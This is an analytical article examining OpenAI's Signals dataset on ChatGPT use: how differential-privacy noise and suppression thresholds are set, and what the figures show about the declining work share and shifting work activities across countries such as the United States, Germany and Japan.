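OpenAI adds the noise to the counts before it calculates percentages. The README gives the example of the share of messages from users with typically masculine names. Suppose the sample has 520 such messages and 480 from users with typically feminine names. OpenAI adds a separate random number to each count, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the random numbers are +3 and −2, the counts become 523 and 478, and the published share is 523 ÷ 1,001 = 52.2% instead of 52.0%.

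The division uses only noisy counts, so it does not weaken the protection any further. It also makes the shares in a group add up to 100% again, apart from rounding.

A work activity's share also depends on the noise in every other activity's count, because OpenAI divides by the sum of all the noisy counts. Positive and negative errors mostly cancel in that sum, so the noise in an activity's own count usually affects its share more.

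### How OpenAI chooses the amount of noise

The noise has to be large enough to hide the effect of one message on all the tables together. A message falls into at most one cell of each table, and its weight for the day is never above 1.5, so it adds at most 1.5 to that cell. OpenAI assumes that one message can appear in up to 21 tables. The sensitivity, Δ, combines these effects by squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root:

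Δ = √(21 × 1.5²) = 1.5 × √21 ≈ 6.87

The README lists 24 tables, of which eleven are global, nine cover only India and four cover only the United States. No message can come from both countries, so an Indian message can appear in up to 20 tables and an American one in up to 15. OpenAI's figure of 21 is therefore slightly higher than necessary. OpenAI uses the Indian tables only for a chart and leaves them out of the download, but they still add to the noise in the other tables.

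OpenAI then looks for a σ that satisfies this condition:

Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε × Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most t. No simple formula gives σ, but the left side shrinks as σ grows, so a computer can quickly find the smallest value that works. Balle and Wang proved that any smaller σ would break the guarantee. The older textbook formula covers only values of ε below 1 and adds more noise than necessary.

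If the 100,000 messages sampled each month for version 1.0 were the entire dataset, δ would be 1/100,000. The condition would then require σ ≈ 13.7 for ε = 2, or σ ≈ 25.6 for ε = 1.

#### The adjustment for sampling

OpenAI can use much less noise than this because it samples only a tiny fraction of all messages. An outsider who knows that someone sent a message still doesn't know whether it was in the sample. *On Sampling, Anonymization, and Differential Privacy* (Li, Qardaji and Su, 2011) proves that this uncertainty strengthens the guarantee. For example, if a procedure uses a random tenth of the records, both e^ε − 1 and δ fall to a tenth of their previous values.

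OpenAI applies the result in reverse. It starts with the ε and δ it wants for all messages, and calculates the weaker values, ε′ and δ′, that the noise has to achieve within the sample. If s is the fraction of messages sampled:

ε′ = ln(1 + (e^ε − 1)/s) and δ′ = δ/s

As a rough calculation, if people send 79 billion messages in a month, a sample of 100,000 gives s ≈ 0.00000127. For ε = 2, ε′ is then about 15.4. If N is the total number of messages, δ′ is 1/100,000 whatever that total is. These values give a σ of only about 2.4. The assumed total makes little difference, since 20 billion messages would give a σ of about 2.6.

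The README loosely defines N as the messages sent in a period "by users in our sample". N can't be the sample size of 100,000, because δ′ would then be about 7.9. A probability can't exceed 1, so the condition would hold with no noise at all.

Li and colleagues' theorem assumes that each record is selected independently, whereas OpenAI draws a fixed number of messages. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) contains a more general theorem that covers fixed-size samples. In such a sample, leaving out one message makes room for another, which can lower one count and raise a different one in each table. Allowing for both changes would increase Δ to about 9.72 and σ to about 3.4. OpenAI's calculation allows only for adding or removing a message, so its noise may be slightly too small for a strict guarantee.

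#### The effect on small and large counts

The table compares the noise with ordinary sampling error, the variation that comes from drawing one random sample rather than another. Each range would contain the result about 95% of the time.

| Source of variation | Count of 150 | Count of 15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise with the sampling adjustment, ε = 2 (σ ≈ 2.4) | 145 to 155 | 14,995 to 15,005 |
| Noise without the adjustment, ε = 2 (σ ≈ 13.7) | 123 to 177 | 14,973 to 15,027 |
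| Noise without the adjustment, ε = 1 (σ ≈ 25.6) | 100 to 200 | 14,950 to 15,050 |
| Sampling error alone | 126 to 174 | 14,760 to 15,240 |

Noise that could change the smaller count by about 3% would change the larger one by about 0.03%. With the adjustment, sampling causes much more variation than noise does, even in the smaller count. For an activity with 150 of a country's 5,000 work messages, noise widens the range from sampling error by about 0.01 percentage points at each end. Without the adjustment, noise would cause more error than sampling at this size.

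OpenAI's README does not give the value of σ or its estimate of total messages, and the files have no column for margins of error. Researchers therefore have to estimate the uncertainty.

### The settings in version 3.0

Rijo reports that version 3.0 uses ε = 1 for July to September 2026 and a higher, less protective value for earlier months. The last quarter in the work-activity file therefore has stronger protection and more noise than the six quarters before it.

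The effect on comparisons depends on whether OpenAI still adjusts for sampling. If it does, then with one million messages a month, 21 tables and the same assumed total of 79 billion, ε = 2 gives σ ≈ 3.0 and ε = 1 gives σ ≈ 3.2. The difference is small because the sampling rate s is so low that changing ε barely affects the logarithm in the formula, and halving ε only lowers ε′ from 13.1 to 11.8. Both values of σ would be higher if version 3.0 has more tables per message. Doubling the number of tables would raise them by about 40%.

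Without the sampling adjustment, σ would nearly double, from 13.7 to 25.6. Noise alone could then easily make a count of 150 appear to rise or fall by a third between the second and third quarters of 2026.

The stronger privacy setting does not raise or lower shares on average, so it can't create a general trend, but it makes large random changes more common in the last quarter. A list of the activities that grew fastest between June and September 2026 would probably include more false results than the same list for an earlier quarter, especially among small activities.

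The larger sample more than offsets the higher σ. Counts are about ten times as large as in version 1.0, while σ rises only from 2.4 to about 3.

### Leaving out small counts

Version 3.0 also suppresses any cell with 100 or fewer weighted messages. When OpenAI launched Signals in February 2026, it promised "strict aggregation thresholds" to avoid reporting on small groups, and this rule gives a specific threshold. The rule also sets a minimum level of precision. For a count just above 100, sampling error is about 20 messages in either direction, or 20%.

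Rijo's account does not specify whether OpenAI compares the threshold with the exact count or the noisy one, a choice that affects privacy. Using the exact count would reveal a little extra information, because a single message could take a cell from 100 to 101 and make a row appear. Using the noisy count reveals nothing extra, for the same reason that calculating a percentage from it doesn't.

A row can be missing even if people brought that activity to ChatGPT. If a researcher treats missing rows as zeros, an activity that goes from 98 messages to 104 will seem to appear suddenly, though its underlying use may not have changed.

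Suppression also makes activities near the threshold look more common than they are. Suppose an activity averages 95 messages a quarter. Random variation would still push it above 100 in about three of every ten quarters, and its count in those quarters would average around 106. A researcher who averaged only the published quarters would overestimate the activity by more than a tenth.

Researchers can use the threshold to estimate the minimum number of messages used to calculate a country's figures. If the smallest published share for a country is 0.8%, that share must represent more than 100 messages, so the country must have more than about 12,500 work messages in that quarter's sample. Noise, weights and rounding make the estimate rough, but it puts an upper limit on the sampling error for each of that country's shares.

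### Why small countries are hard to cover

How well Signals can cover a small country depends first on whether the country file uses the same sample as the rest of the data. In version 1.0, every series came from one global sample. In the version 3.0 README, as quoted by Rijo, OpenAI warns that smaller subsets "have a larger variance". The warning is consistent with a single shared sample, but it doesn't rule out an additional sample for the country figures.

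If all countries share one sample, a country that sends 0.5% of all messages has 15,000 messages in a quarter's sample. At the recent work share of about 32%, 4,800 of those are for work, or about 29 per activity if they are spread evenly over 165 activities. For a count of 29, sampling error alone gives a range of about 18 to 40, so a true share of 0.6% of work messages could appear as anything from 0.4% to 0.8%. Rounding the proportion to three decimal places, as in version 1.0, can shift the figure by another 0.05 percentage points.

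In practice, the threshold would remove a count of 29 altogether. Messages are also spread very unevenly across activities. In the 74 countries with data for every quarter, the ten most common activities made up an average of 51.1% of work messages in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo. A country with 4,800 work messages and this pattern would have about 245 messages for each of the top ten activities and about 15 for each of the other 155. OpenAI could publish the most common activities but would have to suppress most of the list.

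A country would need around 32,000 work messages for one of those less common activities to reach 100, which means sending about 3.3% of all messages in the sample. At most 30 countries could send that large a share, and the real number is certainly far lower because a few large countries send much more. If the country file uses the shared sample and the threshold of 100, OpenAI's description of "165 work activities across nearly 100 countries" can't mean 165 figures for each country.

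Researchers can check this in the file. A country that sends 0.5% of all messages should have hardly any published activities with a share below about 2%, because 2% of its 4,800 sampled messages is 96. If the file contains many smaller shares for such a country, OpenAI must have used a larger sample or a different threshold for the country figures.

Because the sample size is fixed, a country can also lose coverage while its people use ChatGPT more. For example, if a country's messages grow by 20% while the world total doubles, a 0.5% share of the sample falls to 0.3%, or from 15,000 messages a quarter to 9,000. The falling share of work messages has a similar effect. A sample of 15,000 messages would include about 7,700 for work at the July 2024 work share of 51.6%, compared with 4,800 at the current share. Some activities may therefore disappear from a country's figures in later quarters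 even if people there use ChatGPT for them more often.

According to OpenAI's *Signals data* (2026), the February country analysis covered only countries with at least 5 million people. On the October version of its charts page, OpenAI mentions only two reasons for leaving a country off the map: insufficient data and not operating there. Under a rule based on the number of messages, a small country with heavy ChatGPT use can qualify more easily than a much larger one where few people use it. The countries that appear in every quarter therefore tend to be ones where ChatGPT was already popular in early 2025.

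### Protecting messages and protecting people

The privacy guarantee in version 1.0 applies to each message, and one person may send thousands. On its February method page, OpenAI describes the protection more broadly, as limiting the effect of "any single individual (or small group)". The README's calculation does not support that description for people who send many messages, because it only accounts for adding or removing one message.

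The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of messages grows. With ε = 2, one message can change the chance of a result by a factor of up to 7.4. For two messages the limit is 7.4 × 7.4, or about 55, and for ten it is almost 500 million, which is too high to be useful. The unit of protection therefore matters as much as ε. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* includes a project in its main list only if the project has published both its privacy parameters and its privacy unit.

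The actual risk to most users is much smaller than these limits suggest, because OpenAI samples so few messages. If users send 79 billion messages a month, as assumed above, someone who sends 3,000 has about a 0.4% chance that any of them are in version 1.0's sample for that month. Version 3.0's sample is ten times larger, so the chance rises to nearly 4%. Over all 27 months, someone who kept sending 3,000 a month would have about a 64% chance of at least one message being in the data, compared with about 3% for someone who sends 100 a month.

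To guarantee privacy for each person, OpenAI would have to limit how many messages one account can contribute and add enough noise to hide all of that account's messages. A limit of ten messages would make Δ ten times larger. OpenAI would also have to apply the limit before separating messages from their accounts, because it would need to know which messages came from the same account.

The low sampling rate protects users only as long as outsiders don't know which messages OpenAI sampled. If someone knew that a particular message was in version 1.0's sample, only the weaker limit of ε′ ≈ 15.4 would apply, which allows a factor of about five million. Li and colleagues warn more generally that protection based on an observer's uncertainty may not hold when several results are published from the same data.

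Repeated releases also weaken the formal guarantee, because the limits for separate releases add up. OpenAI has published more than one version of the statistics for some months. If it published a month's figures with ε = 2 and a revised set with ε = 1, the combined guarantee would be ε = 3, or a factor of about 20. Drawing a new sample for each version makes it less likely that the same message appears twice, but each new version still reduces the protection.

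## How much ChatGPT use is for work

In July 2024, 51.6% of the messages people sent from individual ChatGPT plans were for work. By September 2026, the share had fallen to 32.2%, as Rijo reports from the version 3.0 files. With a million messages a month, the sampling error on each figure is about 0.1 percentage points, so chance can't explain the 19.4-point drop. If the classifier's error rates stayed the same, its mistakes made the measured drop somewhat smaller than the real one.

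The choice of months may exaggerate the drop a little, because coursework mostly counts as non-work and July, unlike September, falls in the school holidays in much of the world. David Deming (2025), a co-author of the 2025 paper, writes in the blog post *ChatGPT really does offer mundane …* that tutoring and teaching made up 10.2% of messages in the paper's data and fluctuated with the school year. Comparing September 2024 with September 2026 would remove this effect.

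### Work use by plan

In September 2026, about a quarter of messages from Free accounts and 42.4% of those from Go accounts were for work. Rijo highlights these plans because they carry advertising, and says they have moved furthest from work use.

The overall work share allows a rough estimate for the other two plans, Plus and Pro. If Free accounts sent 70% of all messages, the paid plans together would need a work share of about 49% to bring the total to 32.2%. Go's share is below 49%, so the combined share for Plus and Pro would have to be above it. Their combined share is higher than Go's whenever Free accounts send more than about 59% of messages. The files OpenAI described in February contain the work share within each plan, but not each plan's share of messages.

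A change in the mix of plans can lower the overall work share even if nobody changes how they use ChatGPT. Suppose work stays at 50% of messages on paid plans and 25% on Free. If Free accounts go from sending half of all messages to 70%, the overall work share falls from 37.5% to 32.5%. The mix of plans can't fully explain the decline, because the work share has also fallen within the Free and Go plans.

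### Why a falling share can hide growth

Deming reports that work messages grew 3.4 times and non-work messages eight times between June 2024 and June 2025. The table applies these growth rates to 100 imaginary messages, 53% of them non-work at the start, as in the 2025 paper.

| | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work messages | 47 | 160 | 3.4 times |
| Non-work messages | 53 | 424 | 8 times |
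| All messages | 100 | 584 | 5.8 times |
| Work share | 47% | 27% | |

The work share fell by 20 percentage points in a year, even though the number of work messages more than tripled. In July 2025, *OpenAI's new economic analysis* (OpenAI, 2025) put total ChatGPT use at more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At a work share of 27%, that is nearly 700 million work messages a day, up from about 200 million a year earlier.

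Signals has no message counts that would extend this calculation to September 2026, but other figures allow a minimum estimate. Work messages would have fallen since July 2024 only if total messages had grown to less than 1.6 times their July 2024 level (51.6 ÷ 32.2). PPC Land's *ChatGPT usage reaches 700 million users as personal applications dominate platform growth* reports that weekly messages grew by more than 500% in the year to July 2025, which means there were more than six times as many. Even if total use then stopped growing, people were sending at least 3.7 times as many work messages in September 2026 as in July 2024.

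Total use probably kept growing. OpenAI counted 700 million weekly users in September 2025 and referred to more than 1 billion people in August 2026. If the two figures measure the same thing and messages per person stayed the same, work messages would be a little over five times the July 2024 number.

### Why the work share fell

People who already used ChatGPT may have taken up more personal uses, newcomers may have been less interested in work, or work may have moved to enterprise accounts and Codex, neither of which Signals covers. The 2025 paper tested the first two possibilities by grouping users by sign-up date. More than two-thirds of the growth in non-work use occurred within these groups, and Deming concludes that personal messages become relatively more common the longer people use ChatGPT.

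An invented example shows how such a split works. In the first year, 50% of all messages are non-work. A year later, the share is 66% among the same users and 78% among newcomers, who now send 60% of all messages. The overall non-work share is then 73.2%, a rise of 23.2 points. If newcomers had the same non-work share as existing users, the rise would have been 16 points. The change among existing users therefore accounts for 69% of the rise, and newcomers' higher share accounts for the rest.

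The result suggests that newcomers aren't the main cause, but it doesn't separate new personal uses from work that moved elsewhere. When people move their work to an enterprise account, they stay in the same sign-up group and lower its work share. But moving work can't explain why the number of personal messages grew eightfold.

By September 2026, about 68 of every 100 messages in the sample were personal and 32 were for work. If the work share had really stayed at 51.6%, people would be sending about 72 work messages for every 68 personal ones. The other 40, more than half of all the work, would be missing from the sample because they had moved to Enterprise accounts and Codex, on top of whatever companies' accounts already handled in July 2024. This is hard to believe for the first year, when Codex was still small, but more plausible by late 2026. The sign-up comparison also ends in 2025,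 so growing personal use is better supported as an explanation for the early part of the decline than for the later part.

Newcomers did change the user base. Rijo found that between July 2024 and September 2026, the share of messages from people with typically feminine first names rose from 42.2% to 51.8%. The share from people aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% to 30.6%, and the share from those aged 65 and older rose from 0.9% to 2.7%. Only 16% of messages from users over 65 were for work in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary of the 2025 paper. But this age group is so small that its growth would lower the overall work share by only about 0.6 points. The smaller share of young adults probably raises the work share, since many of them are students. The 9.6-point shift toward typically feminine names would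 change the work share by about one point even if the two groups' work shares differed by ten points.

Geography could matter more. In *Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that around 80% of conversations in India, Nigeria and Pakistan were already not for work in mid-2024, and that this share had barely changed since. Brazil reached a similar level after starting from an almost even split in early 2023. If countries like these send a growing part of the world's messages, the global work share falls even if the share within each country stays the same. By May 2025, ChatGPT adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. The study's donated conversations may exaggerate the contrast between countries, though, because a smaller share of participants than of adults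 in general had salaried office jobs.

### Has the trend reversed?

The 2025 paper put non-work use at 73% in June 2025, while version 3.0 puts it at 67.8% in September 2026. This difference comes from the change in method and is not evidence that use shifted back toward work.

The non-work share in Signals was already lower than the paper's before the October restatement. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which compares Australian conversations from the WildChat dataset with global use, cites an earlier Signals figure of 62.7%.

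The shift away from work may have continued since mid-2025 or stopped, depending on the gap between the two series, which started 4.6 points apart. If that gap stayed constant, the paper's 73% for non-work use would correspond to 68.4% in the new series, almost the same as in September 2026, so non-work use would have been flat for more than a year. If the gap was wider in 2025 than at the start, non-work use has kept rising. The June 2025 row of the version 3.0 file would show which is true.

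### Asking, doing and expressing

A separate classifier sorts messages into asking, doing and expressing, based on what the user wants from ChatGPT. In OpenAI's published instructions, "How do I create a budget for this quarter?" is asking, because the user wants information or advice. "Rewrite this email to make it more formal" is doing, because the user wants ChatGPT to produce something. Expressing covers messages where the user wants neither. Deming thinks of doing as output that someone can use in a production process, and of asking as support for decisions.

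In its September 2025 summary, OpenAI classed 49% of messages as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing. United Nations University reports that doing made up 56% of work messages. If work was about 30% of all use, doing made up roughly a third of non-work messages, so it was about 1.7 times as common at work. By August 2026, OpenAI reported that doing was more than twice as common at work as outside it, while asking remained the largest category outside work. The gap has probably widened, although the figures come from different samples.

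The comparison in OpenAI's August report, *From asking to doing*, is between work and personal use, although the title suggests a change over time. The 2025 paper found a shift over time from doing to asking. The two were about even in mid-2024, but a year later asking had reached 52% of all messages and doing had declined, according to Deming. The falling work share would explain part of that decline. If doing stayed at 56% of work messages and 33% of the rest, a fall in the work share from 51.6% to 32.2% would lower doing by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

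Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used the donated conversations to check whether individuals changed, comparing the first and last three active months of 449 people, typically 20 months apart. Expressing rose by 13.7 points, while asking fell by 10.6 and doing by 3.0. People who started using ChatGPT at different times changed in parallel, so newcomers did not cause the shift. In all four countries, work conversations were more likely than others to involve doing.

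The increase in expressing isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's figures. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella defined expressing as sharing emotions, statements or reflections, and had a separate category for messages that fit nowhere else. They labelled each conversation by its most common type of message, so a conversation could be classed as expressing if someone spent several messages describing a conflict with a manager and then asked how to reply. One of them read 400 expressive conversations and found that nearly all also contained a request for information, advice or help with a task.

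Whether a message is asking or doing is also a weak indicator of its economic value. An engineer who asks why a pump keeps failing may save more time than one who has ChatGPT write the maintenance report.

### The decline of writing and technical help

Writing fell from 34.1% of all messages in July 2024 to 21.4% in September 2026. Technical help (programming, maths and data analysis) fell proportionally more, from 13.5% to 4.6%. Rijo found that over the same period, images and other media rose from 2.0% to 8.8%, and practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring and health questions, rose from 26.1% to 28.1%. Practical guidance has been the largest topic every month since March 2025.

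Most of the decline in writing's share seems to have happened early. In the 2025 paper, the share also started at 34%, and it had fallen to 24% a year later. If the two series are close enough to compare, it may have fallen by less than three more points over the following 14 months.

Writing and technical help are both more common in work messages, so the falling work share must have reduced their shares of all messages. By Deming's figures, writing made up about 40% of work messages in mid-2025, while technical help made up 10% of work messages and 5.1% of all messages. This implies that writing was about 18% of non-work messages and technical help about 3%. At those rates, a 19.4-point fall in the work share would reduce writing by about 4 points and technical help by little more than 1. The actual declines were 12.7 and 8.9 points. Most of each decline must therefore have come from the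 topic's share falling among work messages, non-work messages, or both.

If total messages have grown at least sixfold since July 2024, as the volume figures suggest, the number of writing messages has grown at least 3.8 times and the number of technical help messages has about doubled, even though both now make up a smaller share of the total.

Much of this writing starts from text the user supplies. In the 2025 paper's sample, writing made up 28.1% of all messages, and more than half of that was editing or critiquing the user's text (10.6% of all messages) or translation (4.5%). The published topics don't show whether the same holds for work messages alone.

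The October work-activity data suggest that technical help has declined as a share of work use. Over a year, computer tasks fell to 6.7% of US work use. That figure excludes personal messages, so their growth can't explain the drop.

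## Which work activities people bring to ChatGPT, over time and by country

In the first quarter of 2026, "Making decisions and solving problems" accounted for 21.6% of US work messages, more than any other broad activity. According to Rijo, thinking creatively was second, at 15.6%, and documenting or recording information was third, at 11.8%. Over the previous year, the share for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0%, while the share for "Interacting with computers" fell from 11.7% to 6.7%.

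Each of these names covers a group of IWAs, some of which are surprising. The table is based on the codes in OpenAI's February README and on the assumption that Rijo's "advice" is O*NET's category for consultation and advice.

| Broad activity | US share, first quarter of 2026 | Number of IWAs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making decisions and solving problems | 21.6% | 11 | Edit documents; set prices; diagnose equipment problems |
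| Thinking creatively | 15.6% | 27 | Design software; develop business plans; develop safety standards |
| Documenting or recording information | 11.8% | 16 | Prepare instructional materials; write grant applications; take photographs |
| Providing consultation and advice | 9.0% | 11 | Advise on legal matters; advise on technology; counsel people about personal matters |
| Interacting with computers | 6.7% | 6 | Program computers; resolve computer problems; process online data |

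### How much of "decisions" is editing

The work-activity file lists IWAs separately, so a researcher can subtract editing from the 21.6%. Figures in the 2025 paper by Chatterji and colleagues suggest the difference would be large. Writing made up about 40% of work messages in mid-2025, and about 38% of all writing messages in the paper's sample, whether for work or not, were requests to edit or critique the user's own text. If the share was the same for work-related writing, about 15% of work messages were requests for editing.

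Some of those messages would be classified under other O*NET categories. For example, a request to revise a contract also fits "Prepare legal or regulatory documents". Even if only half of them counted as editing, they would make up about a third of the decisions category. This is only a rough guide to the US share, because the paper's figures are worldwide and come from an earlier sample.

In May 2026, OpenAI described work use in the same quarter without O*NET's broad labels and reported that creating written and visual materials was still the leading use, although its share was falling. The activity in Rijo's headline is different, but both descriptions can be accurate because written work is spread across the three largest O*NET categories in the US data.

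The decisions category also leaves out many messages that help someone decide. O*NET classifies evaluating a project's feasibility as judging the qualities of things, and analysing business risks as analysing data. A manager's question about whether opening a second shop is realistic could therefore be left out of the category, even though a request to shorten a memo is included. Americans probably use ChatGPT at work more for writing and editing than for making decisions in the ordinary sense.

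### Whether computer work really fell

O*NET similarly spreads computer work across different categories. Suppose a programmer uses ChatGPT at every stage of building a booking system for a dental clinic. Only one of the six stages below counts as interacting with computers.

| Stage | IWA | Broad activity |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the software | Design computer or information systems or applications | Thinking creatively |
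| Laying out the patient records | Design databases | Thinking creatively |
| Writing the code | Program computer systems or production equipment | Interacting with computers |
| Testing it | Test performance of computer or information systems | Inspecting equipment, structures, or materials |
| Writing the technical documentation | Document technical designs, procedures, or activities | Documenting or recording information |
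| Advising the clinic on how to use it | Advise others on the design or use of technologies | Providing consultation and advice |

Some of the fall from 11.7% to 6.7% could therefore come from programmers asking for different things. Someone who once wanted a short function to check dates may now ask ChatGPT for a complete booking app, and the classifier could label that as designing software. The categories for thinking creatively and for advice both include computer work, and both gained share over the year.

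This probably doesn't explain most of the fall, because technical help has also declined under OpenAI's own topic categories, which group together writing, debugging and discussing code. Growth in personal use explains only a small part of that decline.

The number of US messages about interacting with computers fell only if total work messages grew by less than 75% over the year. Some programming work may also have moved from ChatGPT to Codex or other companies' tools.

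A researcher could measure computer work more fully by adding up the shares of the IWAs for programming, software design, databases, testing and technology advice, whichever O*NET categories they fall under. If the combined share fell by much less than five points, the drop in "Interacting with computers" would be mainly a shift between categories. If it fell by about five points or more, computer work's share would have really declined, at least within individual ChatGPT accounts.

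### Whether work use is spreading out

OpenAI's main finding is that people are using ChatGPT for a wider mix of work. In the 74 countries with data for all seven quarters, the ten most common activities made up an average of 56.0% of work messages in the first quarter of 2025. According to Rijo, that average had fallen to 51.1% by the third quarter of 2026.

These ten activities must be IWAs, not broad activities. In the United States, five broad activities account for 64.7% of work messages, so the ten largest would account for even more. The ten largest broad activities could average 51.1% across the 74 countries only if work use elsewhere were far more varied than in the United States, but Rijo describes Germany's pattern as much the same as the American one.

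The change is modest. On average, each top-ten activity's share of work messages fell from 5.6% to 5.1%, while the combined share of all other activities rose from 44.0% to 48.9%. The top ten of the 165 activities still account for about half of work messages.

#### The same ten activities, or a new ten each quarter

Rijo doesn't make clear whether the ten activities stay the same throughout or are the ten largest in each quarter. The difference matters, for example, in a hypothetical country where editing at first makes up 20% of work messages, programming 15% and marketing 10%. A year later, programming has fallen to 10% and marketing has risen to 15%.

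| How the top two are chosen | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Same two activities (editing and programming) | 35% | 30% |
| Two largest activities in each year | 35% | 35% |

In this country, programming and marketing have only swapped places, so work use is not spread more evenly across activities. A fixed list of activities still shows a five-point fall, about as large as the one OpenAI reports.

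In any quarter, the combined share of the ten largest activities is at least as large as that of any other ten. So if OpenAI picks the ten largest again each quarter, work use became less concentrated, and the original ten lost at least 4.9 points. If OpenAI instead keeps each country's original ten, concentration fell by at most 4.9 points and may not have fallen at all.

OpenAI could also have used one worldwide list for every country. The figure would then measure how much of each country's work use goes to globally popular activities. It could drop because countries were becoming less alike, even if use within each country stayed just as concentrated.

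The combined share of a top ten fixed in the first quarter would also tend to fall by chance, because random error pushes some activities onto the list and their measured shares tend to drop back afterwards. Choosing a new top ten each quarter overstates the total every time, but by a similar amount, so most of that error cancels out when comparing quarters.

#### Other reasons the top ten could shrink

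Programming alone could account for much of the fall. Suppose the top ten start at 56% of work messages, including 8% for programming. If programming drops to 4% because developers move to Codex, and all other activities stay in the same proportions to one another, the same ten activities fall to 54.1%. That would explain nearly two of the 4.9 points without anyone bringing a new kind of work to ChatGPT. Recalculating the top ten without programming would show how much of the fall comes from this shift.

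Personal messages that the classifier mistakes for work could also make work use look more varied. Suppose it recognises 90% of work messages and mislabels 5% of personal ones. If the true work share falls from 45% to 30%, the proportion of messages labelled as work that are actually personal rises from about 6% to about 11%. People ask about different things in private than at work, so these messages would probably add to the less common activities. They could also inflate the share of messages classed as advice, since private questions about health, money or relationships resemble some of O*NET's advice activities.

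The comparison runs from a first quarter to a third quarter, so seasonal work may also affect it. In many countries, teachers prepare for a new school year in August and September, and accountants are busy with annual reports early in the year. The file contains first and third quarters for both 2025 and 2026, so researchers can compare the same quarter in both years. The US changes in advice and computer tasks already run from one first quarter to the next.

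How OpenAI suppresses activities with too few messages to publish could also affect the result. Suppose a country's top ten activities make up 50% of its work messages and suppressed activities make up 20%. If OpenAI removes the suppressed messages before calculating percentages, the top ten appear to make up 62.5%. If the country later sends a larger share of the world's messages, more of its activities pass the threshold, and the top-ten share falls towards 50% without any change in how people work.

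Researchers can check for this by adding up a country's published shares. If they total about 100% with no row for "Other IWA", OpenAI has probably left the suppressed messages out of the calculation. Any "Other IWA" row should not count towards the top ten, because it combines many unrelated activities.

#### New users or new habits

Even if work use has really spread across more activities, individual users may not be using ChatGPT for more kinds of work. For example, if all users are accountants who send 30% of their work messages about editing and 30% about financial data, the top two activities make up 60%. Suppose an equal number of nurses then join and send just as many work messages, 30% about editing and 30% about health documents. Editing stays at 30% overall, but financial data and health documents each make up 15%. The share of the top two activities therefore falls to 45%, even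 though the accountants use ChatGPT exactly as before.

OpenAI's reports support both explanations. In June 2026, OpenAI found that people use ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks over time, while the user base becomes more diverse. That finding covers all use on individual plans, so some of the added tasks may be personal. In its May update, OpenAI listed content creation, health-related documentation and information retrieval among the fastest-growing work tasks, and interpreted this growth as a sign that more professions or industries were adopting ChatGPT.

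Researchers would need to group users by sign-up date, as the 2025 paper did, to separate the two explanations. But the Signals spreadsheets divide messages by characteristics such as country, age and plan. If use became more varied among people who joined in 2024, newcomers could not explain that change. The test still would not show whether those people had found new uses for ChatGPT or had changed jobs.

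The 51.1% is an average across countries. If it counts every country equally, a small country affects it as much as India does, and the top-ten share of all work messages worldwide could have fallen by more or less than 4.9 points, or even risen.

### Germany and the United States

Decisions and problem-solving made up 19.4% of work messages in Germany in the first quarter of 2026, 2.2 percentage points less than in the United States. The share for interacting with computers fell from 12.7% to 8.4% over the year, according to Rijo. Advice and creative work gained share in both countries.

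The German figure for computers was one percentage point above the American figure in early 2025 and 1.7 points above it a year later. If Germany sends 2% of all ChatGPT messages, the sampling error on its 8.4% is about 0.4 points, so the later gap is probably not due to chance. German programmers may have moved to coding agents more slowly, or more of them may use individual accounts. The mix of occupations among users could also differ.

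The fall in computer tasks in both countries is stronger evidence than the 1.7-point gap between them, because consistent classifier errors distort trends less than comparisons between countries. Since the fall occurred in both, it is also less likely to be caused by a quirk in how the classifier handles English.

### Japan and the effect of language

Japan differs more from the United States than Germany does. Thinking creatively is now the largest broad activity in Japan, and the share for making decisions has fallen to 15.9%. Japanese workers may be asking for less help with decisions and more with creative work, but the decisions share would also fall if they were only asking for less editing.

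Language could affect how much editing is recorded, because the label for the same job can depend on how well someone writes English. An employee in Osaka who needs to email a customer in English might draft the email in English and ask ChatGPT to correct it. That request fits "Edit written materials or documents" and counts towards decisions. If the employee instead writes the email in Japanese and asks for a translation, the closest IWA is probably "Interpret language, cultural, or religious information for others", which belongs to a different broad activity.

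Japan's mix of work could also have changed because its group of users grew or changed. If many people outside office jobs started using ChatGPT, the mix would shift even if earlier users continued as before. Japan rose from 43rd to 35th in OpenAI's ranking of countries by messages per person in the first quarter of 2026, but the ranking doesn't show whether this came from new users or from existing ones sending more messages.

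Image tools may also affect the share for thinking creatively, which includes "Create visual designs or displays". After the release of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, OpenAI reported that images and other media had reached 7.8% of messages worldwide, and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. Many of those messages are personal, and some are questions about an existing image. But a country where people make more posters or product pictures for work will have a higher share for thinking creatively. The individual IWAs would show whether visual design, marketing or software design explains Japan's result.

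### Differences in who uses ChatGPT

Two countries with the same jobs can still show different activities, because ChatGPT users are not a representative sample of workers. Age is one difference that OpenAI measures. In its August report, OpenAI found that the share of messages from people aged 35 and older rose by more than 10 percentage points within a year in both France and Czechia. In Southeast Asia, the share rose slightly in six of eight countries and fell in Singapore.

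An invented example suggests how much this could affect the activity figures. Suppose computer tasks make up 12% of work messages from people under 35 and 4% from older people. If the older group's share of work messages rises from 40% to 50%, computer tasks fall from 8.8% to 8.0% overall. In this example, an age shift as large as France's would explain less than one point of a decline like Germany's (4.3 points) or the United States' (5.0 points). Age could matter more for comparisons between countries, where differences of one or two points are common enough to attract attention.

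Signals does not record occupation, which probably matters more than age. A gap in activity shares can reflect how many companies buy enterprise accounts and how many programmers use coding agents, as well as the work people do.

### Lower-income countries

In India, a lower-income country, the pattern of use depends on which product and category are examined. SMEStreet's *OpenAI Signals Report Highlights AI Use Trends In India* reported strong growth in coding, data analysis, learning and work-related use there. By then, ChatGPT had passed 100 million weekly users in India, its largest market outside the United States.

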